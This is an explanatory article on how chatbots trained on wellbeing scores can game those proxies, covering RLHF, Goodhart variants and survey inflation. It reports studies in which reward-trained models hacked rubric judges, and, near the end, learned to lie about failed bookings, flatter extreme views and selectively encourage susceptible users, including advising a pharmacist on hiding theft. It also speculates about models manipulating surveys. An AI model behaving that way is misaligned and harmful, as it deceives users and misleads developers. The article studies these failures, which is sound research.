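# Goodhart effects in chatbots trained on wellbeing measures

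## How a wellbeing score becomes a training target

Chatbot developers can train a model to raise almost any number they can compute from a conversation. Some researchers now want that number to represent the user's wellbeing, meaning how well the person's life goes over weeks and longer, rather than their mood during a chat. Developers can't read this off a transcript, so they need a proxy, a measurable substitute such as a survey answer, a drop in usage, or a grader's rating of how caring the chatbot was.

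A Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when a proxy stops tracking its goal because somebody optimizes the proxy. In this case, a chatbot's wellbeing scores would rise from one version to the next while its users' lives stayed the same or got worse. There is little direct evidence of this from deployed products. Most of what researchers know comes from simulations, related kinds of training such as medical question answering, and theory.

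### Training on a reward

A chatbot begins as a language model that continues text. Developers first train it on examples of good answers until it responds like an assistant, then train it with rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual loop. The model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, and each response receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with the adjusted model. This training changes the model's policy, which is its rule for choosing responses.

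People cannot rate every response a training run produces, so developers collect a limited set of human ratings, typically choices between two responses, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then supplies the reward during training. Developers can also use a judge model, which is a language model that grades responses against written criteria. To measure qualities that only show over a whole conversation, they can use a simulated user, a language model that writes the user's side of the chat in training or testing and can fill in the survey at the end.

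Reward models make mistakes, and training that maximizes their output alone may end up exploiting those mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason why developers typically subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's responses have moved from the starting model's. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over them. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the trained policy favours responses that the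 starting model would almost never give. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence.

Lambert derives the policy that solves the formula: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister. The starting model asks about the sister's side 90% of the time and agrees that the sister is to blame 10% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. The share of agreeing replies rises from 10% to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. The arithmetic is the same whether the extra point reflects a real benefit to the user or a quirk of the raters.

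### What a wellbeing score can measure

"Wellbeing" covers several things that change at different speeds. Momentary mood is how a person feels during the chat or just after it. Life satisfaction is how the person judges their life as a whole, which psychologists measure with questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Long-term functioning is how well the person's life is actually going, meaning whether they make progress on their goals, maintain their relationships, and make decisions they do not later regret.

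Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for chatbots optimized for wellbeing, emphasize long-term functioning and note that mood often moves in the opposite direction. An athlete can be uncomfortable while setting a personal record. Someone scrolling through social media with a bag of snacks may enjoy it while knowing that it does them no good. People also adapt, so an improvement in mood may be gone a month later. A developer who sees that a user feels good at the end of a chat therefore learns something about the user's mood but little about their long-term functioning.

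Developers who want a wellbeing score have three kinds of proxy to build it from.

One wellbeing measure is the self-report, a person's own answer to a question about mood, satisfaction or wellbeing. For example, a chat might end with a single question asking whether the user feels better than when they started. Nobody is better placed to answer than the user, but they answer right after talking to the system being assessed, and their answer mostly concerns the last few minutes.

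Behavioural data is easier to collect, since the product records it anyway. With minutes of use per day, for example, it is hard to know whether a rise or a fall is good. A fall might mean that a lonely user has started seeing friends again, or that the chatbot has become useless to them, and the log looks the same in both cases.

With graded conduct, the developer measures the chatbot instead of the person, for instance by having a judge model mark each reply against a rubric for caring responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses this technique in medicine and science. A language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted items for each prompt, and training uses the score on that rubric directly as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge decides yes or no on each item. A reply earns an item's weight for showing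 a desired property or avoiding an undesired one, and the reward is the total earned divided by the total available.

A rubric for care might have three items: the reply acknowledges the user's distress (weight 3), it asks what the user has already tried (weight 2), and it endorses a damaging plan (weight minus 5). A reply that acknowledges the distress but doesn't ask the question or endorse a damaging plan scores (3 + 0 + 5) / 10, or 0.8. Adding one stock question raises the score to 1.0. An empty pleasantry still scores 0.5 because it doesn't endorse a damaging plan. These scores don't measure what happened to the user afterwards.

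### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and Goodhart later said the damage was worst for the measures that the banks had made into targets. He stated the law that year in an econometric speech at a conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia, according to *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, a blog post by the think tank Radix UK. "Any observed statistical regularity," Goodhart said, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

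The popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is shorter than the original and makes a stronger claim. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits it to Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist writing about examinations in 1997. Goodhart described a tendency, so a proxy could lose part of its link to the goal and still be useful. The practical question for anyone deciding whether to train on a wellbeing score is how much of that link survives.

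Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is closely related to these two. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." In one of his cases, from Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to struggling pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to items on that test. Campbell accepted that test scores were informative under ordinary teaching, but once the scores became the aim, they lost their value as a measure and the teaching got worse too. The second kind of damage matters a good deal for chatbots, because training toward a wellbeing survey distorts users' conversations as well as misleading the developer.

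Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, restate the idea in terms that fit machine learning, saying that optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They separate four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Reward training puts a lot of power into optimizing the proxy, and they note that the importance of the problem depends on how much power is used.

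Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect by training a fairly small language model on medical questions, with rewards from a cheap judge model that graded responses against rubrics. Three much stronger models, which played no part in the training, graded the same responses. The training judge's scores rose sharply, while the stronger judges' scores rose much less and then levelled off. Among the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to credit, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. On HealthBench, a separate test of health answers, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

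A better judge helped considerably. The rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept improving to the end. But strong judges working without a rubric still preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. So even when a judge applies the criteria well, the criteria can leave out something that matters. The judges were all language models, and the answers they assessed were medical and scientific. The result is relevant to using graded conduct as a reward, but it provides no evidence about anybody's wellbeing.

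### The case for optimizing wellbeing anyway

Anderson and colleagues don't think this is a reason to leave wellbeing out of training, because a chatbot trained without it is still optimized for something. Developers already train chatbots on whether a rater likes the next reply, which Anderson and colleagues consider a poor proxy in conversations about personal matters.

One argument is that raters favor agreement and reassurance because they compare single responses within a single session. Retention targets and usage-based pricing add to the problem by rewarding continued conversation. The outcomes that matter appear days or weeks later and aren't recorded in any label, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful. On this view, that does little harm when a chatbot summarizes a document or writes code, because the user can judge the result immediately. The harm comes when people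 ask about relationships and hard decisions. For example, a user might keep asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and single-turn ratings don't capture that effect.

The problem with training on approval has already appeared in a released product. Lambert recounts an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised users when the facts did not justify it. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called it powerful. OpenAI withdrew the update. Anderson and colleagues also rely on experiments. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models make people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for others' benefit, and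 Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow a chatbot's personal advice without their wellbeing improving. These findings make a good case against approval as a training target, but they do not yet show that a model trained on a wellbeing measure would do better.

Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that developers optimize and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Its measures would include follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Study-level evaluations would use established instruments such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire on several aspects of flourishing. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would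 give a short reason tied to the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it. Training would balance several objectives and set explicit bounds on known failures, including unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate, and manipulation.

Three proposed training signals require progressively more resources. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping a user tolerate ambiguity or see another person's perspective. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third ranks whole conversations by whether they ended in less regret or greater clarity, which requires waiting for the results.

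They answer several objections. To the objection that such an assistant would feel intrusive or preachy and drive people away, they reply that the ordinary mode stays the default and nobody has to leave it. They largely accept that long-term measurement is noisy, patchy and a risk to privacy, and ask for minimal data from consenting users. They add that engagement and retention also shape people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits the effect. They answer the charge of paternalism with choice, reversibility and stated reasons, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. To those who would rather fix all this in the product's interface and leave training alone, they reply that they expect a model trained for approval to keep undermining any such fix.

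The reply about noise is the least satisfying of these because it compares the new measures with the old ones as they stand today, before anyone has trained hard on the new ones. Anderson and colleagues mention reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, as a fault of current proxies, but they do not analyse in detail how training could game their own. Their signals can be gamed in familiar ways. A follow-up survey is a delayed self-report, scoring replies for helpful behaviour grades conduct, and a model that predicts a conversation's outcome can be wrong in the same ways as any other reward model. They would let follow-ups into training only "where validated", which is sensible, but a validation study, like the evidence central banks had for their money measures, shows that a measure works before anyone has optimized against it.

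## Four ways a wellbeing measure fails under pressure

How a developer can repair a failing wellbeing measure depends on which of the four Goodhart mechanisms caused the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define the mechanisms by imagining a regulator who has a goal but sees only a metric, and so keeps only the states of the world in which the metric reaches some threshold. For a chatbot, the regulator is usually the developer, the goal is the benefit to users' wellbeing, $W$, and the metric is a score, $S$. The states are the policies the developer could release, and a higher threshold means stronger optimization.

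### Regressional: the winner was partly lucky

In the simplest case, the score equals the true benefit plus an unrelated error:

$$S = W + N$$

A policy with a very high score probably does some good, but measurement error probably also raised its score. The score is the sum of real benefit and error, so selecting for high scores selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, since any inexact metric will diverge from its goal at the top of the range.

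*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against reward models, derives how much of a high score is real. If $W$ and $N$ are independent and normally distributed, a policy with score $s$ has an expected benefit of

$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[W] + \left(s - \mathbb{E}[W] - \mathbb{E}[N]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

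The fraction at the end is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences between policies. Suppose benefit and noise both average zero, and their standard deviations are 1 and 3. The variances are the squares, 1 and 9, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth. A policy that scores 5 then has an expected benefit of 0.5.

Suppose the developer tests 100 policies and releases the top scorer. The scores have a standard deviation of about 3.16 (the square root of 10), and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 7.9 but gives users a benefit of only about 0.8. With a perfect measure, the developer could have found a policy with a benefit of 2.5. Testing 10,000 policies would raise the winning score to about 12.2 and the benefit by 0.4, to 1.2.

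Harder selection still helps a little here, and the main harm is that the developer misjudges how well the chatbot works. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the four-way scheme, questions whether such a mild effect belongs under Goodhart's law. The doubt is reasonable, because a score point corresponds to a tenth of a point of benefit both before and after selection. But this depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that heavy-tailed errors can make further optimization useless or harmful.

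### How small the real signal may be

The noise in that example is invented, but some evidence suggests that real differences in benefit between chatbots are small. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a ninth, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest.

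The eight advice groups covered every combination of three settings in the chatbot's instructions: an emphasis on safety or only a minimal safety prompt, specific actions or general advice, and access or no access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Participants answered ten wellbeing and health questionnaires before the chat, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last round. The researchers combined the answers into one wellbeing score.

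At the follow-up, 75.6% of the advice groups said they had acted on the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also picked up suggestions. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% followed the advice. But people don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that was poorly justified.

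Straight after the chat, the advice groups scored only 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on the combined wellbeing measure. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 below to 0.04 above, so the trial detected no lasting difference.

Comparing the eight advice groups is closer to the problem a developer faces, because the groups in effect used eight versions of one chatbot. The safety and action settings made no detectable difference to wellbeing. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised wellbeing by 0.05 at the follow-up (interval 0.01 to 0.08), which only brought those groups level with people who had chatted about hobbies.

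Participants' lives also changed for other reasons. In every group, roughly 6–8% crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or got markedly worse on those scales, whatever the chatbot's instructions. A rough calculation from the width of the interval around the 0.05 effect suggests that individual scores varied by about 0.4, eight times the effect, for reasons unrelated to personal details. A developer could learn almost nothing from a single user's follow-up answer about which version was better.

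The trial can't show how large the signal is in general. It tested one short conversation with one model in a non-clinical sample, and an extra filter replaced replies that looked harmful. It had no group that skipped the chat, so it compares advice with casual talk but can't show whether either is better than no conversation. Months of daily use could do much more good or harm, and Luettgau and colleagues make the same point about vulnerable users. But a developer who scores single conversations and follows up a few weeks later would be looking for differences about as large as those in this trial.

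### Extremal: the score leaves familiar ground

In the extremal variant, unlike the regressional one, the relationship between score and benefit changes. The developer measured that relationship in ordinary conversations, but training produces kinds of conversations that were rare or absent in the data.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, uses basketball to illustrate the regressional case. Tall people tend to be better at the game, but a team picked by height alone will miss better players. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, illustrates the extremal case, since he needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the two cases to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change abruptly.

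Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to an extremal failure. One is model insufficiency, where a simple rule fits the observed range but is wrong outside it. Suppose the benefit of $k$ reassuring remarks in a conversation is $k - k^2/10$. Ordinary conversations contain zero, one or two of these remarks, with benefits of 0, 0.9 and 1.6. A straight line with a slope of 0.8 fits all three values to within 0.07, so a reward model that has learned the line does very well in validation. Training then pushes the chatbot to reassure more, because each added remark raises its score. At 20 remarks, the line predicts a benefit of about 16, but the true benefit is $-20$.

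The other route is a change of regime, in which the developer has learned the correct relationship for the observed range and a different one holds beyond it. In the formal version,

$$W = \begin{cases} S + x & \text{if } S \le a \\ S + y & \text{if } S > a \end{cases}$$

and the trouble comes when $y$ is far below $x$. Comforting conversation might go with higher wellbeing among people who chat twice a week, and with lower wellbeing among people who have given up other company for the chatbot. No amount of care with the first group would reveal what happens in the second.

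*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that separates this kind of harm from mere disappointment, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it. A proxy qualifies if it correlates with the true reward when the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is doing the talking. Reward hacking occurs if the policy $\pi$ trained on that proxy then does worse than the starting model:

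$$\mathrm{corr}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(S, W) = r > 0 \quad\text{and yet}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[W] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[W]$$

The chatbot with 20 reassuring remarks would count, but the lucky winner among 100 policies would not, because it still delivered 0.8 more than the average.

Maximizing a score can also lead to unfamiliar situations because the score leaves something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a world with limited resources, where more of one good eventually means less of another. In such a world, maximizing a proxy that covers only some of the things that matter drives all the others to their lowest possible value.

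Neth's worked example uses happiness and beauty, which we can replace with comfort and candour for a chatbot. Let the true value be comfort plus candour, $x + y$, and let the limit be $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with neither below zero. A chatbot that starts with 3 of each has a total value of 6. Training on comfort alone takes it to about 4.25 of comfort and no candour, so the total falls to about 4.25. If it had started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, the same training would have left users slightly better off.

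So the harm depends on the starting point. Neth states this as a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when the present state has some of an unmeasured good and any state with none of it would be worse. That seems a safe assumption for a chatbot that is already fairly honest with its users. The theorem describes where optimization ends up, but not how soon the decline begins.

Simulations suggest that the decline is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) paired true and proxy rewards in small artificial decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid, and optimized the proxies with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell. In their geometric explanation, training first moves the policy in a direction that improves both rewards, provided the two are at all similar.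 Eventually the policy reaches a limit on what is possible and has to turn along it, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal. This happens less often when the two rewards are more similar. The 19.3% figure comes from toy problems and can't be used as an estimate for chatbots.

### Causal: moving the needle by hand

People who see their friends often tend to be happier, and they probably mention friends more often in conversation. A developer could find that frequent mentions of friends predict wellbeing, and reward the chatbot for conversations that contain them. The chatbot would learn to bring up the user's friends, but this may not lead the user to see them more often.

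The structure is easy to write down. Let $F$ be time spent with friends, and let it feed both wellbeing and the score, each with its own independent error:

$$W = F + e_1, \qquad S = F + e_2$$

If all three sources of variation have a standard deviation of 1, each extra point of $S$ predicts half a point more of $W$. A developer would find this sizable correlation in any sample of natural conversations. But if the chatbot raises $S$ directly, $F$ and $W$ don't change. Statisticians write this as $\mathbb{E}[W \mid do(S=s)] = \mathbb{E}[W]$, where "do" means that $S$ was set to $s$ rather than observed.

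Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and they describe two other causal cases. In the first, a regulator intervenes on an intermediary between the goal and the metric. If a good life improves people's mood, and a good mood raises their survey answers, a joke just before the survey will raise the answers without improving their lives. In the second, a regulator acts on a shared cause of the goal and the metric. A chatbot that got people to see their friends would raise $F$, which would raise both wellbeing and the score. Users would benefit, but once everybody was seeing friends, the remaining differences in score would be mostly error, and the developer would learn little from them.

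This can happen even when the developer understands the original correlation, because the intervention itself breaks the link. The same problem occurs in medicine with surrogate endpoints, biomarkers that stand in for a patient's health. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a study of whether quality ratings of sales chats predict sales, notes that some treatments have improved a biomarker while making patients worse.

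In the advice trial, whether participants followed the chatbot's advice is a proxy of this kind. Those who did improved more by the follow-up than those who didn't, by 0.11 points on the combined wellbeing score. A company with only that figure might train its chatbot to get users to follow its advice. But the hobby group had a similar gap, of 0.17, and tips about hobbies seem unlikely to help people as much as advice about their marriages or careers. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The randomised comparison supports their caution. Compared with the hobby group, talking about a personal problem raised the share of participants who followed advice by 16 percentage points but did not raise wellbeing.

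The same doubt applies to one of the training signals that Anderson and colleagues propose, which rewards replies that invite the user to take another person's perspective. The research behind it links flexible perspective-taking to emotional wellbeing, but leaves open whether a chatbot's invitations build that skill and whether the skill then improves wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues accept that such markers need validating against outcomes that matter, and here the validation would have to be an experiment.

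### Adversarial: somebody else wants the score

The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish adversarial misalignment, in which an agent already has a goal and uses the regulator's metric to advance it, from the cobra effect, in which the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the metric. The cobra effect is named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

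In their formal model of misalignment, the regulator's score is $S = W + X$, where $W$ is wellbeing and $X$ is error. The agent has a goal $A$ and favours states in which the product $A \cdot X$ is large. Suppose the agent is a company and $A$ is revenue. The company has four versions of its chatbot that are equally good for users, one for each combination of an error of plus or minus 2 and a revenue effect of plus or minus 1. Among these four, a higher score does not predict higher revenue. The company then keeps only the two versions whose product is positive, so one has a positive error and raises revenue, and the other has a negative error and lowers it. Anyone who now picks the version with the higher score also unknowingly picks the one with higher revenue.

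A company that publishes its own wellbeing score fits this definition whenever customers or officials rely on the score. It might survey only people who are still using the product after a month, which leaves out those who quit because the chatbot upset them. It can also choose which results to report. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting and tuning to raters' preferences among the practices that weaken the link between a benchmark and the ability it should measure, until the score increasingly reflects the optimization itself. A team that reruns disappointing surveys and accepts pleasing ones will produce the same effect without anyone lying. The case against companies here rests on their incentives, which differ from firm to firm.

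It is less clear whether a trained model fits the adversarial category. A training algorithm that makes high-scoring replies more likely can exploit a flaw in the score even if the model has no aims, in which case the failure is regressional, extremal or causal. But training might also produce a model that pursues the score itself. Such a model might recognise when a survey is due and try to influence the user's answers beforehand, or target users who are easily influenced.

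*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and did not study this case because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies. It warned that its curves might not hold for stronger models. Models have become far more capable since, so a developer today can't rule out such manipulation by assuming the model is too weak. A developer could test for it by changing the survey and telling the model, without retraining it. A model that has only learned habits will mostly keep them, while one that pursues the score has reason to switch to whatever the new survey rewards.

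*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that it is defined by agents while the other variants are defined by statistics, though its author has since become less worried about the second point. The category does cover very different things, but it is useful because an agent can respond to a correction. If the effect of reassuring remarks changes after the fifth, that threshold will stay the same while the developer measures it, but a company or a scheming model may find a new way around each revised survey.

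### What more data can fix

Testing each policy on more users reduces regressional error if the error comes from sampling. Quadrupling the number of users per policy halves the standard deviation of the noise. In the example with 100 policies, nine times as many users would cut it from 3 to 1. The winner would then score about 3.5, lower than before, but deliver a benefit of about 1.8, more than double the earlier one. More users would not reduce an error that they all share, such as a tendency to give a friendly chatbot the benefit of the doubt.

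*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, since a developer can use Bayes' rule to discount each score by the right fraction. This corrects the forecast, for example by lowering a score of 7.9 to 0.8. But if every score is equally noisy, discounting doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help the developer find a better policy.

To anticipate extremal failures, the developer needs observations from the range that training will reach. A million more ordinary conversations with zero, one or two reassuring remarks would only confirm the straight line more precisely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) shows how a study can collect the necessary data. It reports randomised trials that used a continuous control to turn a model's relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, claimed emotions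 and personal disclosures, up or down, and followed users over time. Such a design can measure what happens to people at strengths that no existing product uses.

Another approach is to collect fresh ratings as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates what this buys. In its experiments a large reward model played the part of the human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. If $d$ is the distance the policy moves from the starting model (the square root of the KL divergence) and the developer splits the journey into $k$ rounds with new ratings in each, the true score comes out as

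$$R = d\left(a - b\log d + b\log k\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the experiments. The new rounds add $b\,d\log k$, so going from one round to four gains twice as much as going from one to two. They offset the losses in the $b$ term, which the paper attributes mainly to extremal effects, and leave untouched the regressional losses in $a$. The formula is a projection from single-round results, and it must fail at some number of rounds.

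This remedy is slow when the measure is wellbeing. Raters can compare two replies in minutes, but ten rounds that each need a three-week follow-up would take 30 weeks. The amount of data needed is also a problem. Reward models in those experiments did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved with more, though the paper found no clean law for the effect of data size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support under any method of learning from them. The experiments also treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so they leave out the difference between what raters prefer and what is good for them, which is the main worry for wellbeing.

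No amount of observational data can fix a causal failure, because more data only makes the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise. The developer has to randomise what the chatbot does and measure whether wellbeing improves. Experiments help less against an adversary, who can adapt once the results are known. In that case, it matters more who collects the data and whether the party being judged can influence which answers count.

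Real failures often mix the variants, but each of the following behaviours has a closest match.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Closest behaviour | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Part of a high score is error | Harm to people unlike the average user, whose difference from the average acts as error | Yes for sampling noise, no for shared bias |
| Extremal | Training leaves the range where the score was accurate | Moralizing and constant reassurance | Only data from the new range |
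| Causal | The chatbot moves the score without moving its cause | Stock referrals to friends or therapists; coldness that cuts usage | Only experiments |
| Adversarial | An agent uses the score for its own ends | Favourable self-reports that a model or company has engineered | Little, unless someone independent collects it |

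## Raising the answers without raising wellbeing

A user's answer to "How satisfied are you with your life?" depends partly on their life, but also on their current mood, their opinion of themselves, their idea of a good life, and their wish to be kind to whoever is asking. The average answer also depends on which users are still around to give one. A chatbot can influence all of these. Training that rewards higher answers will reinforce whatever raises them most easily, which is unlikely to be improving users' lives, because that is slow and difficult.

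### Five ways to move an answer

Mood is the easiest wellbeing measure to change. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* includes a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked with warmer or colder versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated their mood before and after each conversation. The warm versions lifted mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than the cold ones, so a developer who rewarded the mood rating would have chosen them. But at the end of the month, questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing showed no difference between the warm and cold versions, with a margin of error of a twentieth of a standard deviation.

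Flattery changes what users think of themselves. A user told that she handled a quarrel with her sister with great maturity will probably rate the conversation higher, and perhaps her life too, than one told that she owes her sister an apology.

Users may also want to please the chatbot. People are often polite to machines, and warmth may encourage this. In the four-week trial, the warm versions moved users' view of the chatbot about 14 points from "tool" toward "friend", and made them more inclined to say that AI seems conscious. Because self-reports of attachment can mislead, the researchers also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a friend might round a 6 up to a 7, especially if they believe a low mark would hurt it. This is a guess, because the trial did not test whether attachment inflates wellbeing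 answers.

A subtler possibility is that the user's standard changes. Quality-of-life researchers call this response shift, a change in the meaning of a person's self-assessment that occurs when their standards, priorities or understanding of the question change. A patient with a chronic illness might rate her life 7 out of 10 both before and after the illness worsens, because she now counts a day without pain as a good day, when she once would have expected a long walk.

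Suppose a lonely user wants to see friends four evenings a week and manages one. Over several months, a chatbot persuades him that most friendships are shallow and that one evening is plenty. He now has all of what he wants instead of a quarter, so his satisfaction rises even though he sees friends no more often. But lowering someone's standards can also be good for them. A good therapist might help a perfectionist lower hers, and her higher score would reflect a real improvement. The score alone doesn't show which kind of change occurred. It would help to know whether the person would still endorse the new standard after learning how they came to hold it. For chatbots, the concern is so far mostly theoretical.

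Finally, the average rises if unhappy users leave. If 70 of 100 users would rate their lives 7 and 30 would rate them 3, the average is 5.8. If 20 of the unhappy users quit before the survey because the chatbot is unhelpful to them, the average rises to 6.5, although nobody's life has improved. Training could cause this just by favouring a style that unhappy people dislike, even if the chatbot never tries to drive anyone away.

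### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded chatbots for approval from simulated users to see whether training would produce shortcuts of this kind. Companies have reasons to train chatbots on users' approval, since ratings are free and satisfied users tend to stay.

The method was an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO trains the chatbot directly on individual responses marked good or bad, which is what a thumbs-up button provides, so it doesn't need choices between two responses.

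In each round, the chatbot held 160 conversations per environment, each from a different starting point. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot once on those, and used the updated version in the next round. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

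They built four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wants permission to continue.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure.
- In *action-advice*, a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the result affects how they rate the rest of the conversation.
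- In *political-questions*, the user's question reveals their opinion, and they like to hear it confirmed.

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that showed almost no harmful behaviour in three of the four environments before training. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful behaviour in all four. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of dangerous choices, and agreed with extreme political views. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on hiding the theft. Three sizes of Gemma 2, another model family, also became more harmful under the same training.

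Only some people would reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated therapy-talk with a mixed population of simulated users. Most were independent and rated good advice highly. The rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and gave it high ratings when it condoned harmful behaviour. The chatbot could see background notes that hinted at each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the other 98% properly.

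The rate of harm among susceptible users hardly depended on how rare they were. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary of the work, suggests that the absolute number of such users matters more than their share. If 2% of a chatbot's ten million users were susceptible, that would be 200,000 people, and an average score across all users could easily miss the harm to them.

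The chatbot could identify susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour as its cue. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

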